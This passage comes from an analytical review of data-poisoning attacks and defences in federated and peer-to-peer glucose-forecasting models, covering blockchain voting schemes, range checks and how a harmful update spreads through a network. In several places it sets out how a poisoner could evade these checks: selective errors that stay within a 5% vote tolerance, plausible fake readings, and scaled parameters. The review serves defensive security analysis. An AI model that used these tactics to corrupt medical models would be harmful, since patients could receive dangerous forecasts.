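Chance could also contribute to MCGP's reported advantage over pooled training, which is only 0.2 mg/dL for the LSTM and 0.7 mg/dL for NNPG. Sun and colleagues suggest that pooling blurs the differences between patients while local training preserves them. Unequal training time is another possible explanation. The paper lists 5,000 passes of local training for both methods, but MCGP repeats this over 40 rounds. If the pooled model stopped after 5,000 passes, a hospital that trained in half of MCGP's rounds made 20 times as many.

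Even the latest version of the paper has no FedAvg run without the attacker, so it does not directly show how much of the 111 mg/dL error the attacker caused. The clean MCGP run is a reasonable substitute because it computes the same weighted average. Its RMSE of 9.35 suggests that plain averaging would have worked well among the five honest hospitals and that the attacker caused nearly all of the damage.

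A FedAvg run with screening at the server would have been more informative, because it could have separated the effect of the vote from the effect of removing the server. The server could have tested each new average on records from a few trusted patients. An RMSE above 100 would have been obvious at once, and the server could have kept the previous model. If that simple rule had also held the error near 9.6, the blockchain would have contributed nothing to accuracy.

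Two of the eight authors, Yizhe Wen and Jiahao Sun, have a commercial interest in the answer because they are affiliated with FLock.io, whose training platform combines federated learning with blockchain. FLock's *Global healthcare transformed by blockchain-enabled federated learning* (2025) presents the study as the company's own work and reports that the study won the Best Application Award at the IEEE Global Blockchain Conference. This interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it makes the missing run more important, because a screening server is the simpler alternative to the company's platform.

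### The scale of the fake data

Sun and colleagues don't state the units of the fake values, which matters because the scale of fabricated data can determine whether it does more damage to averaging or to pooling. They write that they based the ranges on the normal distribution of patient data and extended them far beyond typical values. This fits standardised data, where most values lie between −2 and 2 and 10 is extreme. In mg/dL, −10 to 10 would be a narrow band around zero, and the negative values would be physically impossible.

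The LSTM's results fit data in mg/dL better than standardised data. On standardised data, zero is the average glucose level, so training towards zero would pull forecasts towards roughly 140 mg/dL. A model that always forecast the average would have an RMSE equal to the standard deviation of glucose, or about 50 under the earlier assumptions. The averaged LSTM's error was more than twice that. However, the averaged NNPG's error of 55 is close to 50, which fits standardised data better.

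If the values were in mg/dL, a check that every reading lies between 40 and 400 would have rejected all of the fake glucose data, although a malicious hospital could skip the check. The same check would catch an honest mistake in units, but we can infer little from the experiment about how much harm such a mistake would do, because the fake patients' values were random. Readings in the wrong unit still rise and fall as real glucose does, so a model can learn something from them.

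A more careful attacker would invent patients whose readings pass any range check. The experiment did not include such patients, so its results do not show whether they would damage the averaged model more or less. They would probably be harder to detect.

### Simulated patients and real ones

The simulated hospitals are unusually alike. With the LSTM, a patient's own hospital produced the best of the five single-hospital models for only two of the five current patients, and the worst for one. Real hospitals differ more, which makes a bad update harder to tell from an unusual one sent by an honest hospital. The similarity also weakens the suggestion that federated training did well by preserving differences between patients, since patients gained so little from their own hospital's model.

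The amount of damage may also differ on other data. In *Impact of Biased Data Injection on Model Integrity in Federated Learning*, Lengl, Benesch and colleagues (2025) had one client inject biased data into a federation of organisations. They found significant harm, but the amount varied considerably between their two datasets.

A limited search in 2026 found no independent replication of the glucose experiment, and no study that poisoned federated training on real glucose data. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024) and *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025) use OhioT1DM, a dataset from real people with type 1 diabetes, but they alter a patient's readings after training, when the model makes its forecast. The simulated attacker replaces low or normal readings with high ones, so that the model forecasts high glucose for a patient who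 does not have it. If the patient then took extra insulin, their glucose could fall dangerously low.

Both studies keep the altered readings within plausible limits. The false values range from 125 mg/dL for a fasting patient, or 180 after a meal, up to 499, the highest value in the dataset. A range check would miss most of them. These attacks affect one patient at a time and don't involve averaging, so they cannot confirm the figure of 111 mg/dL. But they show that attackers can make false glucose data much more believable than random numbers between −10 and 10.

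The closest later experiment on poisoned updates is by Tshabalala and Guo, who simulated ten patients with type 2 diabetes. Each patient's device trains an LSTM and sends its update to a central server. The server discards any update whose distance from the current shared model is more than twice the median, then averages the rest. When 20% of the clients sent random parameters, the server removed 95% of the bad updates and the RMSE rose by at most 3%. For comparison, the attack on MCGP raised the LSTM's RMSE by 2.9%.

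The similar figures suggest, though only weakly, that a server with a simple screening rule might protect a glucose model about as well as a vote among hospitals. Tshabalala and Guo report the attack in a single sentence, without an unscreened run for comparison, and random parameters are probably easier to spot than an update trained on believable fake patients. Their paper also has inconsistencies. For example, they report that the model has about 600,000 parameters, but the layers they describe would have about 32,000.

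Their system also includes a blockchain, which they credit in the abstract with preventing model poisoning. The blockchain stores a digital fingerprint of each model, which would reveal any later change to the model, but a harmful update also has a valid fingerprint. In their attack test, the server's distance rule, rather than the blockchain, removed the bad updates.

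## Voting on each new model, with deposits at stake

MCGP takes its defence from an earlier blockchain scheme, in which clients test each new average on their own data, vote on whether to keep it and lose a deposit if they are outvoted. *Defending Against Malicious Behaviors in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the scheme and tested it on loan records and chest X-rays. It works well against updates that ruin the whole model but is much weaker against those that harm only a few patients. The protection comes from the test and the vote, which don't need a blockchain.

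### The rules of a round

Every client starts with a supply of tokens, a currency that the blockchain keeps track of. A round then goes like this:

1. The system picks some clients at random to train (the "proposers") and others to vote.
2. Each of them puts down a fixed deposit. A client that cannot afford the deposit has to leave for good.
3. The proposers train the current model on their own data and upload their parameters.
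4. A smart contract averages the parameters with the same weights as FedAvg.
5. Each voter tests the average on private data and votes for or against it.
6. If more voters accept than reject, the average becomes the new shared model. Otherwise the previous model stays.
7. After a rejection, all the proposers forfeit their deposits to a pool, and the proposers of the next accepted round share it. Voters in the minority forfeit their deposits to the majority.

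The voter's test compares two scores. If $s_k^t$ is the score of the new average on voter $k$'s data, with higher meaning better, the voter accepts when

$$s_k^t \ge (1-\epsilon)\,s_k^{t-1}$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ allows for the small drops that also occur in honest training. Dong and colleagues set it at 5%. They found that too small a tolerance slowed training, while too large a tolerance left most malicious clients in the system.

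The formula compares each round's average with the previous round's, even if the voters rejected it. A terrible average would then set a very low standard for the next one. A working system would have to compare each average with the last accepted model.

Sun and colleagues' main change for MCGP was to have voters fetch the updates from a public database and compute the average themselves, which avoids the fees that a blockchain charges for computation. Any hospital can repeat the calculation, but it can also study the others' updates for traces of patient data, whereas in FedAvg only the server sees individual updates. Sun and colleagues don't give a voting tolerance or the size of the deposit.

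### Six hospitals, one of them malicious

Suppose hospitals A to F have equal amounts of data and F is malicious. In the first round, A, B and F are the proposers and C, D and E are the voters. F contributes a third of the average, twice its share when all six hospitals train. In the earlier one-slope example, where honest training gives a slope of 1 and random data a slope of 0, the average would be 0.67 instead of 0.83. A patient at 180 mg/dL would get a forecast of 120.

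C, D and E find the new average far worse than the old model and vote against it. The old model stays, and A, B and F all lose their deposits. The hospitals vote on the average, not on the separate updates, so the rules cannot penalise F alone.

In the second round, A, C and D propose, and B, E and F vote. The average is good and the voters accept it, so A, C and D share the three forfeited deposits. After two rounds, the balances are:

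| Hospital | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total, in deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| D | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F (malicious) | −1 | 0 | −1 |

B has done nothing wrong but has lost as much as F. Their balances diverge only over many rounds. If F sends a harmful update whenever it can and the voters always catch it, F loses half a deposit per round on average, while each honest hospital gains a tenth of a deposit. If F starts with enough tokens for eight deposits, it would run out after about 16 rounds, and the federation would have wasted about eight of those rounds on rejected averages.

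Voters in MCGP have the separate updates, so they could spare A and B by testing the average with each proposer left out in turn. The slope is 1 without F and 0.5 without A or B, which identifies F in the first round. This takes one extra test per proposer and gets harder when several proposers are malicious.

### Does dishonest voting pay?

The vote protects the model only if the voters report their results honestly. Dong and colleagues offer a theorem that a rational malicious client will do so. Let $r$ be the malicious share of the voters, and suppose that all of them vote dishonestly while all the honest voters vote the other way. If $r$ is below one half, each malicious voter loses its deposit $\gamma$. If $r$ is above one half, the malicious voters divide the honest voters' deposits and gain $\gamma(1-r)/r$ each. The proof treats every value of $r$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely,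 which gives an expected return of

$$\int_0^{0.5} -\gamma\,dr + \int_{0.5}^{1} \frac{1-r}{r}\,\gamma\,dr = (\ln 2 - 1)\,\gamma \approx -0.31\,\gamma$$

A dishonest voter therefore loses about 31% of a deposit per vote and eventually runs out of tokens.

Under a uniform distribution, malicious voters would win half the votes, which conflicts with the paper's assumption that fewer than half of all clients are malicious. In the paper's experiments, 45 of the 50 clients vote in each round and at most 20 clients are malicious, so dishonest voters can never win and lose their whole deposit every time. The simulation results for dishonest voters fit this better than the 31% figure. Clients began with 64 tokens, and the smallest deposit was 2. A dishonest client that voted in nine rounds out of ten and lost this deposit each time would run out of tokens in about 36 rounds. Dong and colleagues report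 that dishonest voters were out within about 40.

With large panels of voters, then, the theorem understates the penalty. With small panels, however, malicious hospitals can profit from obstructing training. If two of six hospitals are malicious, they are both among the three voters in one round out of five. They can then reject a good average and split the honest voter's deposit, and the three honest proposers lose their deposits as well. Two malicious hospitals cannot force a harmful average through, because that would take two malicious voters and a malicious proposer.

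Dong and colleagues rule out such cooperation between attackers because they consider breaking into several institutions at once very hard. They add that the theorem would also cover a cooperating group, but omit the proof. The claim seems to be wrong. A group that knows how many votes it controls can vote dishonestly when it has a majority and honestly otherwise. If the honest voters all agree, each member would then gain about 0.19 of a deposit per vote under the theorem's uniform distribution.

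The assumption of rationality is also doubtful. The proof treats tokens as a client's only payoff, but a client that cared only about tokens would not send harmful updates, since it loses a deposit whenever the voters catch it. The malicious clients in the experiments nevertheless send harmful updates until they run out of tokens. An attacker willing to lose tokens by proposing harmful updates would probably also be willing to lose them by voting to accept such updates.

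Honest voters can also lose their deposits. Suppose one hospital treats mostly children, and the new averaged model is worse for children but better for adults. The hospital votes against the model, is outvoted by hospitals that treat mostly adults, and forfeits its deposit. Over time, it would do better to vote the way it expects the others to than to report its own result. The penalty thus discourages objections from the hospitals most likely to notice harm to an unusual group of patients.

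### The loan and X-ray experiments

Dong and colleagues ran their main test on records from Lending Club, a company that arranged loans between individuals. The model had to predict whether a borrower would repay. They split the data equally among 50 clients, and in each round five clients trained and the other 45 voted. The malicious clients used a simple form of data poisoning but, because of the theorem, always voted honestly.

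The second test used 60,000 chest X-rays and the ten most common diseases in the collection. The clients' data differed more here, as hospitals' data do, although every client had examples of all ten diseases. Each deposit was 32 of a client's initial 64 tokens, so two rejections in a row were enough to leave a proposer with nothing. The results were:

| Malicious clients | Loans, FedAvg | Loans, with voting | X-rays, FedAvg | X-rays, with voting |
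|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.975 | – | 0.695 | – |
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.677 | 0.683 |
| 20% | 0.946 | 0.969 | 0.640 | 0.688 |
| 30% | 0.801 | 0.952 | 0.594 | 0.676 |
| 40% | 0.709 | 0.955 | 0.483 | 0.673 |

The loan figures are accuracies, averaged over the last 50 rounds. One caption in the paper labels them AUROC, but the text describes them as accuracy both where it defines the measure and where it introduces the results. The X-ray figures are AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random image with a disease above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5, so the averaged X-ray model was no better than guessing when 40% of clients were malicious. Pooled training without an attack reached 0.971 on the loans and 0.733 on the X-rays.

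Voting made almost no difference when 10% of the clients were malicious. With five proposers from 50 clients, more than half the rounds would then have had no malicious proposer, even without expulsions. At 40%, only about 7% of the first rounds would have had none. Plain averaging's loan accuracy also became erratic at that level, with a standard deviation of 0.266 over five runs, compared with 0.021 for voting, so its mean of 0.709 combines very different outcomes.

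A high share of malicious clients also harmed honest ones. When 40% of clients are malicious, an honest proposer has about an 89% chance of sharing its first round with at least one malicious proposer. Dong and colleagues found that a large deposit could drive out honest clients along with malicious ones, while a small deposit slowed convergence.

Dong and colleagues write that voting had a larger advantage on the more difficult X-ray task, but this is true only at 10% and 20%. At 30% and 40%, the advantage was larger on the loans. The two measures also aren't directly comparable.

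These results are good evidence that testing an average before accepting it prevents a collapse, but weaker evidence for the rest of the scheme. Every voter was honest, so the experiments never combined harmful updates with dishonest votes. Like the glucose experiment, they also lacked a comparison with a server that tests its averages. There is again a commercial interest, since FLock.io partly funded the work and three of the eight authors were affiliated with the company.

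The experiments also evaluated the final model with the same measure the voters used. If an update did harm that this measure cannot detect, neither the voters nor the researchers would notice it. Dong and colleagues exclude such harm by assuming that attackers want to lower the model's overall performance.

### What a vote on average error can miss

In the glucose experiment the vote had an easy job, since plain averaging with the fake hospital gave an RMSE of 111 mg/dL. A more selective attacker could leave most forecasts alone. Suppose that MCGP's model has its clean RMSE of 9.35 and an attacker makes it wrong by 30 mg/dL on 1% of readings, all of them dangerous lows. A patient heading for 50 gets a forecast of 80, which is in the healthy range. The new RMSE is

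$$\sqrt{0.99 \times 9.35^2 + 0.01 \times 30^2} \approx 9.8$$

This is an increase of about 4.5%. If the 5% tolerance of Dong and colleagues were applied to an error, where lower is better, it would allow errors up to 9.82, so every voter with this mix of readings would accept the model.

The smaller the group of readings, the larger the error that can pass:

| Share of readings affected | Largest error within the 5% tolerance (mg/dL) |
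|---|---|
| 4% | 18 |
| 1% | 31 |
| 0.5% | 43 |
| 0.1% | 95 |

The damage can also build up, because each average only has to come within 5% of the last accepted one. An attacker who stays just inside this limit could push the RMSE from 9.35 to about 15 in ten accepted rounds, though honest training in between would undo some of this. Comparing each average with the best model so far, instead of the latest, would stop the drift.

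Recent work on medical images suggests that this kind of selective damage is realistic. In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers across five clients and tested backdoors triggered by a mark in the image. Under FedAvg, however, the attack cut accuracy on ordinary images of kidney cells from 59% to 32%, so any vote would have rejected the model.

The results were more worrying for two variants of FedAvg: FedProx, which discourages local models from moving far from the shared one, and FedBN, which keeps some layers out of the average. On the kidney cells, the poisoned models' accuracy on ordinary images stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of the clean models' 46% and 42%, while the backdoor worked on 97% to 100% of marked images. In five of the six runs, the drop in accuracy was within a 5% tolerance.

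Those models performed poorly even before the attack, which makes its near-perfect success harder to interpret. FedProx did better on images of bowel tissue, with a clean accuracy of 75.5%. Its accuracy after the attack was 76%, so a hospital voting on accuracy would have had no reason to object, even though the backdoor worked on 51% to 56% of marked images.

Such an attack may need very little data. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* cites security studies in which 100 to 500 poisoned samples were enough to plant a backdoor in a health care model, whatever the size of the dataset. It also describes a hypothetical case in which 250 altered images among a million make a radiology model miss early lung cancers, mostly in certain demographic groups. The errors look like existing inequalities in health care, and nobody finds the cause for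 years. The case illustrates why overall accuracy is a poor way to detect poisoning.

Testing groups of readings separately would help. In *BaFFLe*, Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) had clients judge each updated model by its performance on separate classes of images. They report that this caught every backdoor attack they tried on two sets of non-medical images, with a false-positive rate below 5%. Glucose forecasts don't come in classes, but voters could calculate separate errors for readings below 70 mg/dL, in the target range and above it. The attack on low readings would then stand out, because the error in that group would roughly triple.

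Each voter has few dangerous lows to test on. In the glucose experiment, a hospital set aside 5% of one week's data from five patients for validation, or about 500 readings. If 1% of them are dangerous lows, the hospital has five, and all five could come from the same 25 minutes of one patient's night. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found the same problem in critical-care models, even with more than 250,000 hospital admissions. It looked for groups of patients on whom two models disagreed, but only a broad group of heart patients was large enough for a clear result. A smaller group defined by age and heart disease showed a large but very uncertain disagreement.

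Hospitals could set aside more data for voting, but this would leave less for training. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, suggest concentrating on the cases that are easiest to poison. Their method identifies these cases using only a clean model, but it was not developed for glucose data. None of these tests would reveal a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the voters' records.

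### The same test on a server

A server with trusted validation data, for example from volunteers who agree to share their glucose records, could run Dong and colleagues' test with the same formula. It would never need a malicious client's vote. All six hospitals could train in every round, which would reduce F's share of the average from a third to a sixth.

The hospitals' private data cover more kinds of patients than a single test set, and an attacker cannot easily prepare an update to pass tests on data it has never seen. But a server can get both advantages by sending the averaged model to the hospitals and counting their votes, as BaFFLe already did without a blockchain. A server can also combine the updates differently. In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, taking the median instead of the average greatly reduced the harm from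 heavily poisoned data.

Beyond the voting itself, the blockchain removes the need to trust a central server. A dishonest or compromised operator could ignore the votes or send out its own model, and neither validation data nor voting at the server would prevent this. With smart contracts, the hospitals can check that the system followed its rules. Dong and colleagues say they used a blockchain because the server is a single point of failure. The glucose attack was different because it came from a hospital, while the server was honest.

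The ledger also keeps a record that is hard to alter, so if a model harmed patients, investigators could see which hospital sent each update and how each hospital voted. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* describes an e-health system with two blockchains and evaluates its defence against poisoning separately from the auditability of the ledgers. This separation is useful because screening is meant to prevent harm, while a record helps after harm has happened. In tests of that system, attacks by 20% of the clients cut accuracy from about 94% to between 75% and 85% before the defence was applied.

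Deposits are the third addition. Smart contracts can collect forfeits automatically, without a lawsuit or a trusted treasurer. Hospitals could also write penalties into an ordinary contract. The advantage would be that a person could decide whether a bad update was an attack or a mistake in units, whereas the voting scheme charges the same forfeit for both.

In the loan experiment, each update took up 587 KB, and storing one from each of the 50 clients took almost 29 MB. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that voting and running the blockchain need extra computing power, and that they have not solved the problem of averaging large models on the chain. MCGP reduces the load on the chain by moving the averaging elsewhere. However, hospitals are expected to obtain its tokens before they join, for example by buying them on an exchange, and many public hospitals might find that harder than sharing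 a server.

In *Secure healthcare data management using federated learning, blockchain, and explainable artificial intelligence*, a review of 26 studies, Bhardwaj and Sumangali (2026) consider public blockchains a poor fit for health care because they are slow and expensive to run. They prefer a consortium blockchain, which only authorised organisations can join, but warn that it is complicated to govern. Six hospitals would have to agree on who may join, who maintains the software and who settles disputes, and if they can do that, they may also be able to agree on someone to run a server.

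## Peer-to-peer glucose forecasting and how a bad model spreads

GluADFL, the peer-to-peer method of Piao and colleagues, forecasts glucose about as accurately as FedAvg and keeps working when most patients' devices are offline. They did not test it against malicious participants. A small calculation shows that when devices have few neighbours, a harmful device does most of its damage nearby. But GluADFL's last step averages the models of all devices, which passes some of the damage on to every new patient.

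### How GluADFL trains

The name is short for glucose prediction by asynchronous decentralised federated learning. "Asynchronous" means that devices can drop out and rejoin without making the others wait. Each client is one patient's device, such as a phone. All devices start with random parameters. In each round, the active devices exchange parameters, average them and train, and the rounds repeat until the error stops falling. The final average of all the devices' parameters is the "population model", which is meant for patients who have too little data to train their own.

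In the averaging step, device $n$ has the parameters $w_n$ and a set $N_n$ of active neighbours, and computes

$$\hat{w}_n = \frac{1}{|N_n|+1}\left(w_n + \sum_{m \in N_n} w_m\right)$$

where $|N_n|$ is the number of those neighbours. Every model in the average has the same weight, however much data its device holds.

Piao and colleagues tried three network shapes. In a ring, each device has two fixed neighbours. In a cluster network, the devices in each small group all connect to one another, and certain members link each group to the next. In a random network, each device contacts up to seven others, and the links change every round. Patients who want to exchange models only with people they know could choose a ring or a cluster.

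### Accuracy on real patients

The team used sensor readings from four studies of people with type 1 diabetes. The paper reports 298 participants in total, but its dataset table adds up to 293. The model was an LSTM that received the last 12 readings. The paper describes these as two hours of data, but at five-minute intervals they cover one hour.

The RMSE on later readings from the patients who took part in training was as follows, in mg/dL:

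| Dataset | Patients | Pooled training | FedAvg | Ring | Cluster | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OhioT1DM | 12 | 19.65 | 19.65 | 19.74 | 19.65 | 19.66 |
| ABC4D | 25 | 22.42 | 22.27 | 22.73 | 22.42 | 22.28 |
| CTR3 | 30 | 20.02 | 20.00 | 20.30 | 20.07 | 20.00 |
| REPLACE-BG | 226 | 20.31 | 20.33 | 20.87 | 20.70 | 20.34 |

The random network matched FedAvg to within 0.01 mg/dL on every dataset. The ring was up to 0.54 mg/dL worse, and did worst on the largest dataset, where information has furthest to travel. In a ring of 226 devices, a model takes 113 rounds to influence the device on the opposite side.

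Piao and colleagues also used a version of RMSE that adds a penalty for the more dangerous errors, where the forecast is too high when glucose is low or too low when it is high. On this measure, too, the random network was within 0.3 mg/dL of both FedAvg and pooled training. Without an attacker, then, removing the server barely reduced accuracy.

These errors are about twice those of MCGP, but MCGP had simulated patients and more inputs, so the two can't be compared directly.

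Taking part improved patients' forecasts only modestly. Training the population model further on a patient's own data gave an RMSE 0.40 to 0.83 mg/dL lower than training a model using only that patient's data from the start.

### Absent devices and harmful ones

Piao and colleagues made a share of the devices inactive in each round to imitate phones that are busy or switched off. With random links, accuracy fell noticeably only when more than 70% were inactive. The ring was less robust, and with 90% inactive, its RMSE was 1.1 to 1.4 mg/dL higher than the random network's on the three smaller datasets.

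The paper calls GluADFL robust to inactive devices and different network shapes, but it does not mention malicious participants. Its 70% limit therefore does not show how many harmful devices, if any, the method could tolerate.

Averaging handles a missing device better than a harmful one. Suppose a device and its two neighbours all have the correct value of 1 for some parameter. If one neighbour goes offline, the device averages the two remaining values, (1 + 1)/2, and still gets 1. If that neighbour instead sends 0, the wrong value is included in the average and the device gets (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67. When a device is offline, the average lacks its patient's data, but this matters little if other patients' data are similar.

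Offline devices can also make an attack stronger. In a ring, a malicious device normally makes up a third of each neighbour's average. If that neighbour's other peer is offline, the malicious device's share rises to a half.

*Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning* (2024) examines how offline devices and poisoning affect a similar kind of peer-to-peer training. When most devices were offline most of the time, the honest ones learned more slowly. The attack also became weaker because the malicious devices were offline too, but a real attacker could avoid this by keeping them online.

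### One harmful device in a line of ten

Suppose ten devices are connected in a line, and the one at the left end is malicious. Each device's model has a single parameter. The nine honest devices have data that best fit a value of 1, while the attacker always sends 0. In each round, every honest device averages its value with those of its neighbours and then trains, which moves the result halfway to 1.

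If the honest devices all start at 1, the first round affects only the attacker's neighbour. That neighbour averages 0, 1 and 1, which leaves it off by 0.33, and training then reduces the error to 0.17. In the second round, the neighbour is off by 0.39 after averaging, and the next device is off by 0.06. The error reaches the third device in round three, at 0.01. It spreads one device further each round, and each honest device reduces it before passing it on.

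The errors settle where averaging adds as much error as training removes. Let $e_i$ be the error of the $i$-th honest device after averaging, and $s$ the share of the error that is left after training, here one half. For every honest device except those at the two ends,

$$e_i = \frac{s}{3}\,(e_{i-1} + e_i + e_{i+1})$$

The attacker's neighbour receives the attacker's full error of 1, so $e_1 = (1 + s e_1 + s e_2)/3$. The last device has only one neighbour and averages two values instead of three.

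With $s = 0.5$, each device's error is about 21% of the previous device's. The attacker's neighbour is off by 0.42, the next device by 0.09 and the third by 0.02. Errors beyond the third device are negligible.

If a server averaged the same ten clients, all of them would receive the same model, with an error of

$$e = \frac{1 + 9se}{10} = \frac{1}{10 - 9s}$$

which is 0.18. The line thus protects eight of the nine honest devices better than the server does, but the attacker's neighbour is more than twice as badly off. If the parameter is the slope of the earlier glucose example, a patient at 180 mg/dL should get a forecast of 180. The server's model gives 147. In the line, the averaged model gives 105 to the attacker's neighbour and 177 to the third device.

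Because the harm is concentrated in one patient, the average error can hide how severe it is. Over the nine honest devices, that average is only 0.06, a third of the server's figure.

The same mathematics describes how opinions spread. *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026) describes the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions but stay partly attached to their own initial opinion. Honest devices behave like these people, with their data in place of the initial opinion. The attacker is a "fully stubborn" agent, who influences others but never changes.

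### When local training is weak

The protection depends on how strongly each device's own data correct the model between averages. If training closes only a tenth of the gap per round, each device passes on far more of the harm. The table gives the errors after averaging, once they have settled:

| Share of the gap closed per round | 1st honest device | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 9th | Server, all clients |
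|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.000002 | 0.18 |
| A tenth | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| A hundredth | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.92 |

With a tenth, the attacker's neighbour is still worse off than under a server and everyone else is still better off, but the differences are smaller. With a hundredth, even the ninth device is off by 0.39. The neighbour is slightly better off than under a server, because the attacker reaches only one device directly, while a server passes the attacker's influence to all nine.

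Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, prove that a single participant can eventually pull every honest participant all the way to its own value by never changing that value. The proof requires a path of influence from the attacker to every honest participant, and training steps that shrink towards zero, as in many training schedules.

GluADFL may be closer to the lower rows of the table than to the first row. Its printed algorithm takes one gradient step between averages, and the team chose the learning rate from values between 0.00001 and 0.001. The amount that such a step corrects a damaged LSTM depends on the data and the damage, so only an experiment could show how quickly the harm would fade as it spreads from device to device.

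### More connections make the network act like a server

Now suppose that all ten devices are neighbours of one another. Each honest device averages ten models, including the attacker's. A server that weighted the models equally would compute the same average, so the errors are again 0.18 and 0.53. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) treats server-based learning as the special case of a fully connected network, where a harmful update that passes unfiltered reaches every device in one round.

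In some medical proposals, every hospital sends its model to all the others. Salmeron, Arévalo and Ruiz-Celma (2023), in *Benchmarking federated strategies in Peer-to-Peer Federated learning for biomedical data*, simulated this with five hospitals, each of which combined all five models. They did not test an attack, but under plain averaging one malicious hospital's model would make up a fifth of every combined model, just as it would with a central server.

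The attacker's own group can be worse off in a cluster than with a server. In a cluster of five with no outside links, the attacker has a weight of one fifth. If each round of training closes half the gap, the other four members settle at an error of 0.33. Links to honest clusters would lower this error but would also spread some of the harm to those clusters.

GluADFL's random network is sparse in any one round, but its links keep changing. A malicious device can influence seven others in the first round, and with the most favourable links its influence could reach all 226 patients in the largest dataset within three rounds. If every device always has seven partners, the attacker appears in a given device's average in 7 rounds out of 225, with a weight of one eighth each time. Its average weight is therefore 0.39%, close to the 0.44% it would have with a server.

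The random network was the most accurate of the three because it spreads information quickly, but it would spread a harmful model just as quickly. The ring would best limit the spread of such a model, but it was the least accurate.

### Where the attacker sits and what it sends

The attacker in the example was at the end of the line, the weakest position, with only one neighbour. Moving it to the middle would give it two neighbours and, with training that closes a tenth of the gap, would double the honest devices' average error from 0.16 to 0.33.

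Gabrielli and Tolomei measured how the positions of malicious participants affect an attack, using simulated networks of 50 participants, five of them malicious, that learned to recognise handwritten digits. One network had ten well-connected participants at its core and forty at the edge. After 30 rounds in that network, a backdoor worked on 17% of marked images when the malicious participants were placed at random, and on about 60% when they held the most influential positions.

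They also found that a backdoor in a ring survived only some steps from its source, which fits the calculation for the line. But in other networks, honest participants with no malicious neighbour picked up the backdoor from honest neighbours that already had it. A patient who exchanges models only with trusted friends can therefore still receive a backdoor that reached those friends through their other contacts.

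Sabella, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Built-In Robustness of Decentralized Federated Averaging to Bad Data* that bad data on a single device did little harm, even when that device was the best connected, although server-based learning was more robust in the long run. The device trained normally on corrupted images of one digit, a much milder problem than a deliberate attack on the model's parameters.

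Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* that under plain neighbour averaging, one malicious device that edits its parameters can shift even a distant device's model by any amount. Each device along the way divides the false value by the number of models it averages, so the attacker multiplies the value by those numbers in advance.

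In the ten-device line, every device's error grows in proportion to the attacker's distance from 1. To put the farthest device off by 1, the attacker would have to keep sending about −405,000 when training closes half the gap, but only about −82 when it closes a tenth. Such values would ruin the nearer models first. Neighbours could easily spot them by checking what they receive, but GluADFL's devices don't do this.

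Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023), in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, point out that a malicious peer can also send each neighbour a different model, designed to cancel what that neighbour receives from others. They conclude that decentralised learning is always less robust than server-based learning. However, they assume an attacker who can see every message on the network, which a real attacker usually could not.

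### The final average

GluADFL's last step undoes much of the containment. The population model is a plain average over all devices, so the attacker has the same weight in it regardless of its position or number of neighbours. In the ten-device line, the attacker sends 0 and the nine honest devices send their trained values. The resulting model is off by 0.13 if training closes half the gap and by 0.23 if it closes a tenth. Both errors are smaller than the server's, but they reach every recipient of the model, including those the line had protected.

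An attacker could also behave well throughout training and send a malicious model only for this final average. If nine honest devices each sent 1, an attacker sending −9 would set the population model to 0. Honest devices could repair some of the damage from an attack in an earlier round, but no round follows this one. Piao and colleagues don't specify who computes the average, and whoever does so acts as a server for that step.

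Patients who took part in training have some protection, because they can keep their own device's model or train the population model further on their own readings. A newly diagnosed patient has few readings with which to train or test the population model, and so has to use it unchanged. Giving new patients a copy of one device's model would avoid the final average, but that device might be the attacker or one of its neighbours.

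## Server against peers under the same corruption: two experiments

Two experiments each compared training with and without a server on the same corrupted data, and they got opposite results. In *Robustness Against Data Integrity Attacks in Decentralized Federated Load Forecasting*, Shabbir, Manzoor and colleagues (2024) found that peers forecast electricity demand better than a server-based federation when one client was under attack. Sabella and colleagues had fifty devices learn to recognise handwritten digits, and the server-based model performed better by the end.

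Neither experiment is medical. In both, the server and the peers use plain averaging without screening, so the comparison tests the removal of the server more directly than the ledger experiments, which removed the server and added a vote at the same time. However, the load study's headline figures greatly overstate the peers' advantage, which is probably due largely to how the team measured errors and how seldom the peers exchanged models.

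### One attacked client among ten

Shabbir and colleagues used three public datasets of hourly demand from PJM Interconnection, a grid operator in the United States, with ten clients for each. A small neural network predicted demand from five inputs: the demand an hour, a day and a week earlier, and the averages over the past day and the past week. Training lasted 30 rounds, with five passes through each client's data per round. The team measured mean absolute percentage error, which is the same calculation as MARD.

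An intruder poisoned client 1's data by reversing the daily trends, so that demand appeared to fall when it had risen. The paper gives no exact formula, but one way to do this is to reflect each reading about the day's mean. Readings of 10, 12, 16 and 14 have a mean of 13 and become 16, 14, 10 and 12. The mean and the spread stay the same, and in this example so does the set of values, so a range check would not detect the change. Glucose records altered in the same way would show glucose falling after meals, which is far more believable than the random numbers in the MCGP experiment.

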